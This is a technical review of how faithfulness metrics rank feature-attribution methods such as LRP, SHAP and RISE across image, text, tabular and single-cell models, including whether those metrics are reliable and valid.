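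The area a class covers also affects how its LRP map looks. LRP divides a class's output among the pixels, so if two classes have similar outputs, the one that covers more of the image gets less relevance per pixel. In another image, the highest pixel score was 0.02 for farmland and 0.18 for a smaller built-up area. On a shared colour scale, a reader might think the classifier had found much weaker evidence for farmland. Tests that rank pixels within one map are unaffected, because scaling all the scores by the same positive factor doesn't change their order.

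## Results on language, tabular and scientific data

Data other than images have different features, and researchers remove them in different ways. A sentence may have a few dozen tokens (word pieces) instead of 50,176 pixels, and a token has no natural blank replacement. Researchers delete the token, block the model's attention to it, or set the vector of numbers that represents it to zero. Deleting a token shifts the later ones forward, while the other two methods leave a gap, so the model may respond differently to each.

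Tables often have few features, so Shapley values can be computed exactly. Eight columns, for example, have only 256 subsets. But categorical columns complicate faithfulness tests. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) used 32 datasets with between 4 and 1,776 features, of which 37% were categorical on average, and gave each category its own column of zeros and ones. With this encoding, if a test sets the "Paris" column to zero for a person who lives in Paris, the row no longer lists any city for that person.

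RISE's mask grid has no direct counterpart in text or tables. The grid works because neighbouring pixels tend to belong together, whereas the order of a table's columns is arbitrary and related words can be far apart. One could still keep each token or column at random and average the outputs, but this would lose the smoothness that shapes RISE's image maps. SHAP carries over more easily, but *AtMan* (2023) reports that LIME and SHAP need several hundred thousand runs of the model, which is impractical for large language models. Short inputs need far fewer runs, but the three newest language benchmarks described here leave out both SHAP and RISE. They compare LRP or its relatives with other methods, so they cannot rank LRP, SHAP and RISE against each other.

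### LRP against removing one token at a time

In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues reported that AttnLRP, their version of LRP for transformers, was more faithful than existing methods on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did not solve the problem of noisy gradients in these large networks. Achtibat and colleagues used the epsilon rule for the language models, so this result, unlike their result on vision transformers, doesn't depend on tuning γ.

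You et al. compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP on BERT and also computed leave-one-out scores by blocking attention to one token at a time. The table gives the symmetric relevance gain, where higher is better.

| Method | Film-review sentences (SST) | Full film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Attention rollout | 0.35 | 1.47 |
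| Integrated Gradients | 0.12 | −0.72 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the rest of the network. On single sentences, leave-one-out almost matches the two versions of LRP, but on full reviews its gain is less than half of theirs. This is probably because long reviews repeat their evidence, as the aerial images of farmland did. If a reviewer calls a film dull five times, hiding one mention barely changes the output, so leave-one-out gives each mention a score near zero.

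You and colleagues use leave-one-out as the reference that LRP should approximate, but their results on full reviews raise doubts about that choice. Both versions of LRP correlate only weakly with leave-one-out on these reviews (about 0.25), yet both do far better than leave-one-out when tokens are removed one after another. A low correlation with leave-one-out is therefore poor evidence that an attribution is unfaithful on long texts.

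On the single sentences, the best method also depended on the direction of the test. Leave-one-out had the best LeRF area (1.11, against 0.88 for AttnLRP), while AttnLRP had the best MoRF area (0.05 against 0.33, where lower is better).

### Using grammar as the answer key

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) evaluates attributions without removing any of the input. A language model predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, and each method explains the difference between the logits for the two forms. An attribution does well if it gives high scores to the verb's grammatical subject. The benchmark contains about 29,000 samples from natural text, and the evaluation includes only those the model gets right.

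The table shows the mean reciprocal rank. Each sample scores 1 if the subject's highest-ranked token comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not run | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 0.637 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
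| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient times input | 0.316 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

ALTI-Logit also divides the output among the tokens. It treats attention weights as constants, like CP-LRP, but does not pass contributions back through the dense layers. It ranks first on GPT-2, while AttnLRP ranks first on Llama 3. The order of the two versions of LRP also reverses between these families, and the researchers could not explain why, since the networks are built from mostly similar parts. An LRP result from one family of language models may therefore not hold for another.

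The answer key is valid only if the model relies on the subject. In "these old keys are", a model could instead predict the plural verb correctly from "these". A faithful attribution would then lose marks for highlighting "these", which is Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human-made labels. Counting only correct predictions makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Errors in the answer key also affect scores. In an earlier benchmark, the key listed the first subject in the sentence, even when it belonged to another verb, and ALTI-Logit scored a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 on GPT-2 small. With the correct subjects, it scores 0.81.

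Another of the paper's metrics requires a positive score for every token in the subject and a zero or negative score for every token outside it. This answer key can be wrong, because a faithful explanation of the verb form need not give zero or negative scores to the rest of the sentence. Gradient times input came first, with results between 0.50 and 0.61, although random token scores get 0.50. AttnLRP got between 0.33 and 0.41.

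### When random scores come second

Some metrics for text remove tokens at random instead of in ranked order. Soft sufficiency rescales the attribution scores to lie between 0 and 1, then keeps each token with a probability equal to its score. If the attribution is good, the model's output should barely change. Soft comprehensiveness removes each token with that probability, and the output should change a lot. Both metrics use all the scores, but an attribution with high scores overall keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test.

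Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured how the amount of retained information affects faithfulness scores. On IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, the expected number of words kept was 80 for random scores, 20 for DeepLIFT and 8 for value zeroing, a perturbation-based method that sets one token's representation to zero and measures the effect. Random scores ranked second of eight on soft sufficiency with 0.132, ahead of DeepLIFT with 0.087, and value zeroing ranked last with 0.032.

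Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the m scores have a set average π:

(1/m)·Σ_i s_i^α = π

Every method then keeps the same expected number of tokens. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve. On IMDb, the corrected ranking was closer to the reverse of the original than to the original. Random scores fell to last place and value zeroing rose to the top two on both Llama and Mistral, another language model.

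The running example shows both the problem and a limit of the solution. It compares a flat attribution, which gives every feature 0.9, with the Shapley values rescaled to (0.6, 0.6, 0.8). If the test keeps each feature with a probability equal to its score, the expected output is 2·s3 + 3·s1·s2, where s1, s2 and s3 are the scores of the three features.

| Average share kept | Flat attribution | Shapley values |
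|---|---|---|
| No control (0.9 and 0.67) | 4.23 | 2.68 |
| π = 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.86 |
| π = 0.83 | 3.75 | 3.72 |

Without the control, the flat, uninformative attribution performs much better than the Shapley values. The Shapley values perform better with half the features kept, but the flat attribution is slightly better again with 83% kept. The reason is the same as for RISE's keep-probability. When most features are present, x1 and x2 matter more than x3, but the Shapley values rank x3 first. Averaging over π hides this switch, so the curve is more informative than the area under it.

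After the correction, the real methods are hard to tell apart. On one of the two models, their average sufficiency over five datasets ranged from 0.459 to 0.505, compared with 0.427 for random scores. DeepLIFT ranked first. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above 0.5.

The comprehensiveness results are less reassuring. On one model, random scores got the best result of all nine methods on SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average on both models, but on one of them it would rank fourth without BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages of text. Its BoolQ result there was 2.398, while no method exceeded 0.82 on any of the other four datasets.

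The dataset also decides between DeepLIFT and value zeroing on ordinary deletion and insertion. Huang and Chan count how often the predicted class changes, so higher is better for deletion and lower is better for insertion. These are the results for Llama:

| Dataset | Deletion, value zeroing | Deletion, DeepLIFT | Insertion, value zeroing | Insertion, DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.262 | 0.196 | 0.083 | 0.124 |
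| SST2 | 0.346 | 0.305 | 0.175 | 0.202 |
| BoolQ | 0.249 | 0.296 | 0.190 | 0.099 |
| Average | 0.286 | 0.266 | 0.150 | 0.142 |

Within each dataset, the same method wins on both deletion and insertion. Value zeroing wins on the two sets of film reviews, and DeepLIFT wins on BoolQ. The winners are the same on Mistral. The best method therefore differs by task. On average, value zeroing does better on deletion and DeepLIFT does better on insertion, but only because DeepLIFT's lead on BoolQ is larger for insertion than for deletion.

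Huang and Chan also tried keeping the attention weights from the original text while they altered the tokens. This version should suit CP-LRP, which also treats attention weights as fixed, but they did not test any form of LRP.

### Tabular data

In 2023, *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compared faithfulness metrics on tabular classification problems and found that they disagreed, so users could not tell which explanation to choose. A 2026 study shows how one metric can favour a method on tabular data.

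Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, compared SHAP with LIME on California Housing (house prices, eight features) and Wine Quality (eleven features). They trained 85 models on each dataset and kept those with an error within 15% of the best, which left 16 for California Housing and 27 for Wine Quality. For 50 test rows per dataset, they shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount and checked whether the change in prediction matched the SHAP and LIME scores.

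| Check | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of scores with changes in prediction (higher is better) | 0.626 | 0.711 | 0.290 | 0.313 |
| Top feature fails to move the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Low-scoring features that still have an effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Top two scores out of proportion to their effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |
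| Two models share a top feature but respond in opposite directions | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |

LIME is ahead or level on everything except the last check on California Housing, where SHAP leads by one percentage point. But a fixed shift measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, which can rank features differently from their contributions, so these results alone don't show that LIME is more faithful. In the earlier linear model, with weights of 1 and 3 and the input (4, 1), SHAP with a baseline of zero correctly gives the features' contributions as 4 and 3. Shifting each feature by the same amount moves the output three times as far for x2, so this test would mark SHAP's ranking as wrong. LIME would pass if it fits its linear model to the feature values directly, because it then returns the weights.

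The test therefore measures how sensitive the prediction is to each feature, which is closer to what LIME estimates. If the metric had replaced the features with zero, SHAP would have scored best on this linear model. Spieker and colleagues also ran a removal test, in which SHAP's scores were clearly positive, between 0.73 and 0.88 on California Housing and between 0.27 and 0.36 on Wine Quality.

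Spieker and colleagues also found that, regardless of the shifts, LIME almost always ranked the same feature first for every model. Pairs of models had different top features in only 3% of cases on California Housing and under 1% on Wine Quality, compared with 10% and 12% for SHAP. One feature may really dominate, or LIME may smooth over differences between the models. The study does not determine which.

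Pereira and colleagues' larger benchmark compares LIME and Kernel SHAP with *feature ablation*, which replaces features and records the change in output. One of the benchmark's metrics also replaces features, then compares the change in output with the scores the method assigned. If the method and the metric both replace one feature at a time with the same value, feature ablation gets a perfect result by construction, much as SHAP does on the metric it minimises.

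Quantus, the toolkit Pereira and colleagues used, also shows how much these metrics depend on images. Bommer and colleagues had applied it in 2023 to climate data arranged as images. Its removal test requires an image, so Pereira and colleagues reshaped each table row so that its columns could serve as pixels. They found that explanation quality did not consistently follow whether the models' predictions were right. The complexity of the dataset and the distribution of its features seemed to matter more.

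### Single-cell models

Biologists use large pretrained models to classify cells by gene activity. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) tested attributions on two kinds, Cell2Sentence and scGPT. Cell2Sentence, adapted from language models, reads a cell as a list of gene names sorted from most to least active. scGPT reads gene names together with their activity levels. The table gives the symmetric relevance gain, measured on the logit of the predicted cell type.

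| Method | Cell2Sentence, Pythia-410M | Cell2Sentence, Gemma2-2B | scGPT, blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, AttnLRP rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Random scores | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

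Rezaei Jafari and colleagues picked LRP because it had the highest gain on every model, then used the same test to choose the combination of rules for each model. Choosing rules with the test that later ranks the method is a problem, but its effect here seems limited because even the lower of the two LRP results beats every other method on all three models. On the Pythia version, though, the margin is only 1.198 to 1.160, small enough that the choice of rules for the other layers could account for it.

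In a check against known biology, LRP ranked established marker genes (genes biologists use to identify a cell type) higher than chance or a simple ranking by gene activity did. This makes the attributions plausible, but a model can classify cells correctly without using the genes in a reference list.

A simulated dataset allowed a stricter check because the researchers set the regulatory links between its 128 genes themselves. They then trained a model to predict what happens when an experimenter alters one gene. LRP's scores for the input that names the altered gene agreed well with the effect of removing that input, with a rank correlation of 0.81. LRP's scores for the activity of individual genes recovered the true links only modestly.

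The model probably did not use the genes' activity in the way the simulation did, because masking those genes directly did hardly better than comparing the scores with randomly rewired links. The second result therefore does not by itself show that LRP failed. The links describe how the data arose, and the trained model may compute its predictions differently.

### Why LRP does better here than on images

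LRP does well on language and cell models but ranks low on faithfulness in LATEC, the image benchmark from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. LRP rules made for transformers, fewer features and a different metric could each contribute to the difference.

The evidence for LRP's rules is the strongest. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* proves that LRP on a transformer equals gradient times input after a few changes to how the gradient passes through the non-linear steps, such as treating attention weights as constants. Comparing the two methods therefore shows the effect of the rules alone, because the network, inputs and metric stay the same. On GPT-2 small, the rules raise the mean reciprocal rank from 0.353, which is no better than random, to 0.706. On the Pythia version of Cell2Sentence, they raise the symmetric relevance gain from −0.600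 to about 1.2. LATEC used the positive-weights rule throughout its vision transformer, so it tested LRP without these rules.

LATEC's convolutional networks have no attention layers, so better rules for attention cannot explain LRP's low ranks on them. The number of features might explain those ranks. The smaller Cell2Sentence model takes 200 genes as input, and a vision transformer typically divides a photograph into 196 patches, whereas LATEC's pixel tests rank 50,176 scores, many of them noisy. But LRP also ranked low on the two LATEC metrics that remove whole regions, so having fewer units to rank is not enough by itself to raise LRP's rank. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran two of their models with both 200 and 1,000 genes, but they did not report how the attribution methods compared at each gene count.

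The choice of metric probably matters less. Both You et al. and Rezaei Jafari et al. measured the symmetric relevance gain, which LATEC did not use, but AttnLRP also led on Llama 3 in the grammar test, which does not remove any input. LRP also ranked low on both insertion and deletion in LATEC, so combining them would be unlikely to raise its rank much.

The BERT, grammar and single-cell comparisons also tested LRP against a different set of methods, without Expected Gradients and DeepSHAP, which ranked near the top in LATEC. Two of them included Integrated Gradients, which did worse than random scores on scGPT and had a negative gain on full film reviews. Expected Gradients averages the same kind of gradient over many baselines, so it might fail on these transformers for the same reason, or the extra baselines might prevent that. Until someone tests it on them, LRP's lead there is only over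 a weaker set of methods.

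## Whether the metrics measure faithfulness

The conflicting rankings have two possible explanations. On the *measurement-error reading*, faithfulness is a single property that the metrics measure badly, because of noise and artefacts from removing input features. On the *different-properties reading*, each metric measures a different real property of an attribution, and all of these properties are called faithfulness.

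If measurement error causes the rankings to disagree, they should converge as researchers use more images, more random subsets and cleaner ways of removing features. If the metrics measure different properties, each metric's ranking should stabilize, but in a different order. Both explanations could be true for different pairs of metrics.

A low correlation between two metrics fits either reading. A standard formula from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental traits, helps to separate them:

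observed correlation = true correlation × √(r_A·r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the *reliabilities* of the two metrics, meaning how well each would correlate with a repeat of itself. If both are 0.5, two metrics of the same property would correlate at only about 0.5. A low correlation is therefore evidence that the metrics measure different properties only if both are reliable. A reliable metric may still lack *validity*, meaning that it may not measure the intended property. For example, a metric that always ranked the methods alphabetically would be perfectly reliable but would not measure faithfulness.

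### Agreement between images

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested the metrics' reliability by ranking attribution methods separately on each image and comparing the rankings. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 photographs and scored maps from an edge detector and four attribution methods, including DeepSHAP, deep Taylor decomposition and gradient times input (equivalent to LRP's epsilon rule on their network). The metrics were MoRF removal, LeRF removal and the sensitivity-1 correlation.

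They measured agreement between the images with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings are random. Tomsett and colleagues concluded that the metrics can be unreliable for individual maps, depend on implementation details, and do not measure the same underlying notion. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* extended the analysis to more methods, more metrics and eight datasets. Alpha was low for most metrics, and insertion had one of the lowest values on nearly every dataset.

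Even a perfect metric could have a low alpha, because one method may be more faithful than another on some images and less faithful on the rest. A low alpha is therefore weaker evidence of measurement error than it may seem. It does mean that a benchmark average is a poor guide to which map to trust for a particular image.

Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether the images that score well with one explanation method score well with the others. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) reuses this check. But a metric that returned the classifier's confidence regardless of the explanation map would get a perfect result, so a high result is weak evidence that a metric measures faithfulness.

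The most direct test is to repeat a measurement with nothing changed. Tomsett and colleagues did not do this because their methods and network were deterministic, but some metrics use random sampling. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* showed the advantage of segments over single pixels in sensitivity-n by running the metric 100 times on each image with new random subsets. The variation between those runs is strictly measurement error.

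### Small gaps and large changes in rank

Rankings discard the size of the gaps between methods. If three methods score 0.501, 0.500 and 0.300, first and second place look as far apart as second and third. A tiny change in score can swap the first two, so metrics that nearly agree can rank the methods differently. When many methods have similar scores, the same small change can move one of them several places.

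Suppose deletion scores vary between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.2, and method A beats method B by an average of 0.01 on 400 photographs. If we treat the two sets of scores as unrelated, the gap has a standard error of 0.014 and could easily be chance. But both methods explain the same photographs, and much of the variation comes from photographs that are easy or hard for both. A *paired test* removes this shared variation by subtracting one method's score from the other's for each photograph. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error is 0.05/√400 = 0.0025, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.005 to 0.015, so the lead is unlikely to be chance.

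A's average advantage is also small. If the differences follow a bell curve, A does better on only 58% of photographs, and Krippendorff's alpha for the two methods is below 0.03. A metric can therefore rank methods reliably on average even though its rankings for single images are almost random.

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* recommends using paired tests to compare each method with random scores, then comparing methods by the *probability of superiority*, the share of images on which one method beats another. On most metrics, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of ImageNet photographs, but on handwritten digits DeepLIFT won on more than half of the images by almost every metric. The metrics largely agree within each dataset, yet the ranking changes between datasets, so some conflicts between benchmarks come from the data and the networks rather than the metrics.

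A confidence interval of this kind accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of photographs. It can be very narrow even when a different baseline or patch size would reverse the result.

### Random maps that beat real methods

*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) compared nine real methods, including RISE, with three dummy maps made without the classifier. One dummy had random scores, one was the output of an edge detector, and one was a bright spot in the centre of the image. The study tested six faithfulness metrics on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks, and on 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with one.

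No metric consistently ranked all three dummies poorly. Pixel flipping and *selectivity*, which removes patches instead of pixels, both ranked the random map highly with ResNet-50. One version of monotonicity ranked the central spot best or worst, depending on the dataset.

The central spot's good score may be correct. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so the spot may cover pixels that the classifier uses. But a metric that scores one map at a time can't detect that the map would have been the same for any classifier. The random map's good score is harder to justify. Scattered replacement pixels can disrupt a classifier whatever they hide, which is probably why the output fell quickly. Using more photographs would not remove that error, because it pushes the result in the same direction every time.

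Random scores have done well on text too. They came second of eight on soft sufficiency until Huang and Chan made every method keep the same amount of text.

### Settings that favour a chosen method

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, showed that a researcher could choose the winner of a faithfulness comparison without doing anything that looks improper. They compared LRP, Kernel SHAP and the plain gradient by the area under the MoRF curve, where lower is better. Changing only the removal operator gave these results on handwritten digits:

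| Removed pixels become | LRP | Plain gradient | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 25.19 | 20.23 | 23.94 |
| Blurred | 19.31 | 22.96 | 24.87 |

LRP moves from last place to first. Both operators are common in published work.

They then searched 18 combinations of settings (three step sizes, three removal operators, and scores normalised or not) for ones that favoured each method. If normalising only rescales the scores, it can't change their order, so the search covered only nine distinct combinations. On a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods win. On ImageNet, the plain gradient stayed ahead in every comparison they reported.

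Some of the wins on the X-rays were slight. The plain gradient beat Kernel SHAP 19.61 to 19.99 under the settings chosen for the gradient, and Kernel SHAP won 19.55 to 19.95 under the settings chosen for it. The comparison used 500 images and reported no paired test, so these two wins may be within sampling error. LRP's move from last to first on the digits involved much larger gaps. A researcher who tried only one combination of settings could get either result by accident.

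Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, had already proposed MetaQuantus, a tool for identifying reliable metrics. Wickstrøm and colleagues cite that work as earlier evidence that results are sensitive to such settings. To guard against this sensitivity, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the *mean resilience rank*, which ranks the methods under every combination of settings and averages the ranks. On its scale, 0 is best and three equally good methods would each get 0.33. Across four datasets, LRP got 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and the plain gradient 0.41. These scores correspond to average places of about 1.9, 1.9 and 2.2 out of three, so LRP and Kernel SHAP were nearly tied.

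Averaging across settings makes it harder to pick one convenient setting, but researchers still have to choose which settings to include. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the computation required and the dependence of a method's rank on which other methods are compared. In their ImageNet results, the plain gradient has the worst average rank, even though it has the best score in all four combinations they printed. Either those four combinations are unusual or the ranks contain an error.

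The defence makes most sense if the differences between settings are measurement error, because averaging can cancel errors. If different settings measure different properties, it is unclear what the average measures.

### How the metrics correlate

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* computed the correlations between metrics across images, separately for each method, and then averaged over the methods. Most pairs of different metrics had low correlations. Versions of one metric that differed only in the removal operator agreed much better. These are the ImageNet results:

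| Metric | Average colour and blur | Average colour and noise | Blur and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Insertion | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Removing segments, highest-ranked first | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

By the formula above, two versions of deletion could hardly correlate at 0.87 if their results were mostly noise. Noise in deletion therefore cannot explain its low correlations with other metrics, and the explanation that the metrics measure different properties fits better. The argument is weaker for insertion, because switching to a noise-based removal operator sharply reduces the agreement between its versions.

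An image with a high output may keep a high output under every version of deletion, regardless of the attribution map. Part of the agreement may therefore come from the images rather than the quality of the attributions.

Stassin and colleagues avoided this by averaging each method's scores over all 2,000 images, then comparing the metrics with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of methods two metrics put in the same order. No pair of faithfulness metrics had a significant correlation in all three tests. The closest pair, two metrics that correlate attribution scores with falls in output, had correlations of 0.82 and 0.73 for the two ImageNet networks. By contrast, two metrics of how concentrated a map is had correlations between 0.94 and 1.00.

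Averages over 2,000 images contain little sampling noise, so using more images would probably not make the faithfulness metrics agree. This counts against the simplest measurement-error explanation, but it does not rule out artefacts of removal, which affect every image. With only 12 maps to rank, a correlation could also be moderately large without being statistically significant.

The baseline mattered much more in this comparison. For pixel flipping, the method rankings from some pairs of baselines had a tau below 0.2, while for selectivity every pair was above 0.85. This doesn't necessarily contradict the high correlations for deletion in the table, because those come from comparing images within one method and removing only 15% of the pixels. But selectivity also ranked the random map well on ResNet-50, so its ranking may be wrong even though it is stable across baselines.

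### Regions that cannot affect the output

Better evidence about validity comes from models for which part of the correct attribution is known. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) introduces a test that uses such a model, *DiFull*. The test arranges four photographs in a two-by-two grid, passes each through the network separately, and gives each its own final classification layers, so the output for the top-left photograph provably cannot depend on the other three. The bottom-right photograph belongs to the same class as the top-left one, to catch methods that highlight anything typical of the class. The metric is the share of positive attribution that falls on the correct photograph, and a uniform map scores 0.25.

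The extended study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), added LRP, mainly with the positive-weights rule. LRP and gradient times input scored almost perfectly, while RISE did poorly. Neither study included SHAP. Exact Shapley values with a fixed baseline would also pass, because they satisfy the dummy axiom.

Rao and colleagues attribute RISE's result to its random masks, which show pixels from the wrong photographs together with pixels from the right one. The RISE formula offers a further explanation. Suppose the running example has a fourth feature, x4, which equals 1 and which f ignores:

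| Method | Scores for x1, x2, x3, x4 | Share on features that can matter |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, positive weights | 1.5, 1.5, 2, 0 | 100% |
| Shapley values | 1.5, 1.5, 2, 0 | 100% |
| RISE, p = 0.5 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.75, 1.75 | 82% |
| RISE, after subtracting the output without the feature | 1.5, 1.5, 2, 0 | 100% |

RISE correctly ranks x4 last but gives it a nonzero score, as it does with any ignored feature. If the DiFull studies used raw RISE scores, the metric counted this offset as error, along with any real errors. Using more masks would not remove the offset, and Rao and colleagues did find similar results when they raised the number from 1,000 to 6,000 in some experiments. They also found that RISE located the right photograph well in about half the cases, so noise or real errors must explain some of the other cases.

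LRP's near-perfect result on DiFull depends on how the network is built. Rao and colleagues added two neurons that carry equal and opposite signals from the other photographs. The signals cancel, so the output stays the same, but the positive-weights rule now gives nearly all the relevance to those photographs, which cannot affect the output. In the running example, if two separate neurons add 10·x4 and −10·x4 to the first hidden neuron, the positive contributions become 1, 1 and 10, so x4 receives 2.5 of the 3 units of relevance and x1 and x2 get 0.25 each. The 0-rule and the Shapley values do not change. Nobody would train such a network on purpose, but it proves that passing DiFull on one network does not make the rule reliable in general.

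DiFull also cannot detect errors within the correct photograph, so Rao and colleagues call a good result necessary but not sufficient. In the running example, scores of (0, 0, 5, 0) would get 100%.

### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) addressed the problem of artefacts by rendering 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. A program can remove any part cleanly, and the training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered test images are not out of distribution.

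Their *single deletion* test removes one part at a time and computes the rank correlation between the parts' attribution scores and the resulting drops in output, rescaled so that 0.5 means no correlation. *Completeness* combines several tests of whether the parts an attribution marks as important are the ones that matter, and is different from the axiom about sums. *Target sensitivity* tests whether the attribution changes correctly when the researchers ask about a different species. Higher scores are better on all three.

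| Network | Method | Single deletion | Completeness | Target sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | RISE | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | RISE | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-50 | Gradient times input | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| ViT-B/16 | RISE | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| ViT-B/16 | Chefer LRP | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Chefer LRP is a version of LRP made for vision transformers, and gradient times input stands in for the LRP 0-rule on the two ReLU networks. The study did not include SHAP. RISE ranks first on single deletion for every network, but on each network another method beats it on at least one other test.

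Most of these gaps look too large to be noise. When Hesse and colleagues trained the vision transformer a second time, the result for Integrated Gradients changed by 0.031 on single deletion and 0.037 on target sensitivity. On the same network, RISE and Chefer LRP differ by 0.05 on single deletion and 0.20 on target sensitivity. However, Hesse and colleagues did not run this check for RISE or Chefer LRP. The gap of 0.02 on ResNet-50 could well be chance.

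Two parts of the completeness score in *FunnyBirds* resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The *preservation check* keeps only the parts marked as important and tests whether the prediction stays the same, while the *deletion check* removes them and tests whether it changes. Seven methods on the vision transformer also have a single deletion result, and the two checks rank these methods in the same order. The rank correlation between that order and the single deletion order is only 0.04. The preservation check's correlation with single deletion is 0.5 on VGG16 and 0 on ResNet-50, although each of these figures is based on five methods.

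The tests therefore still disagreed even with clean removal. Single deletion tests how well an attribution ranks five parts by their separate effects, while the two checks test whether it selects a good set. An attribution can rank the parts well without selecting a good set, or the reverse, as we would expect if the tests measure different properties.

Agreement between the two checks is less informative than it looks, because an attribution that marks every part as important passes both. Keeping every part preserves the prediction, and removing every part destroys it. For this reason, Hesse and colleagues added a penalty for marking unimportant parts as important.

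### Are these models too simple?

Success on artificial birds might not carry over to ordinary photographs. Tomsett and colleagues had tried something similar with images generated by simple rules, but they knew the correct maps only for very simple models, and the results did not match what they saw with more complex models and datasets. Hesse and colleagues compare their dataset to a controlled laboratory experiment and recommend using it alongside tests on natural images. They also acknowledge that single deletion assumes the network processes each part separately, which it may not do.

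DiFull is closer to ordinary use because it keeps real photographs and a network trained on ImageNet. Rao and colleagues got similar results with a less artificial version, in which neighbouring photographs can influence the output slightly. When they let the network process the whole grid normally, LRP did badly with γ up to 0.01 and well with larger values. But in this last test, an attribution outside the correct photograph may be faithful, because the network can use features of one dog as evidence for another.

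In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) compared ten methods for explaining a network that answers questions about pictures of simple scenes. Some of their conclusions contradicted earlier studies. Wickstrøm and colleagues note that tests of whether an attribution falls in a known region have few settings to manipulate. However, like the grammar test, these tests assume that the network used the region marked as correct.

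Another test where the right answer is partly known works on ordinary networks and does cover SHAP. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* modifies a photograph with a patch designed to change the classifier's prediction, then measures how well the highest-scoring pixels match the patch. Methods with coarse maps, including Kernel SHAP, tended to do better than the others, while deletion tended to favour different methods. This metric had the highest alpha of all the metrics on the large photographs. But if only a few pixels of the patch caused the change, a fine map that marked just those pixels would be faithful and still score badly.

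In all these tests, a clear failure is more informative than a success. A method that assigns importance to a region with no influence has made a mistake that it may repeat elsewhere. But even if it avoids this mistake in a simple case, it may still fail in a network with more complicated interactions.

### Which reading fits which metrics

Measurement error better explains the noise in sensitivity-n with single pixels, and it is the more likely explanation when pixel flipping favours a random map.

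The view that the metrics measure different properties fits the conflict between removing one feature and removing or keeping several. This conflict appears in the running example, where we know every output exactly, and in FunnyBirds, where the network has learned to handle missing parts. The view also fits metrics that use the size of the scores, since each has its own best attribution. More images or better infilling will not make these rankings agree.

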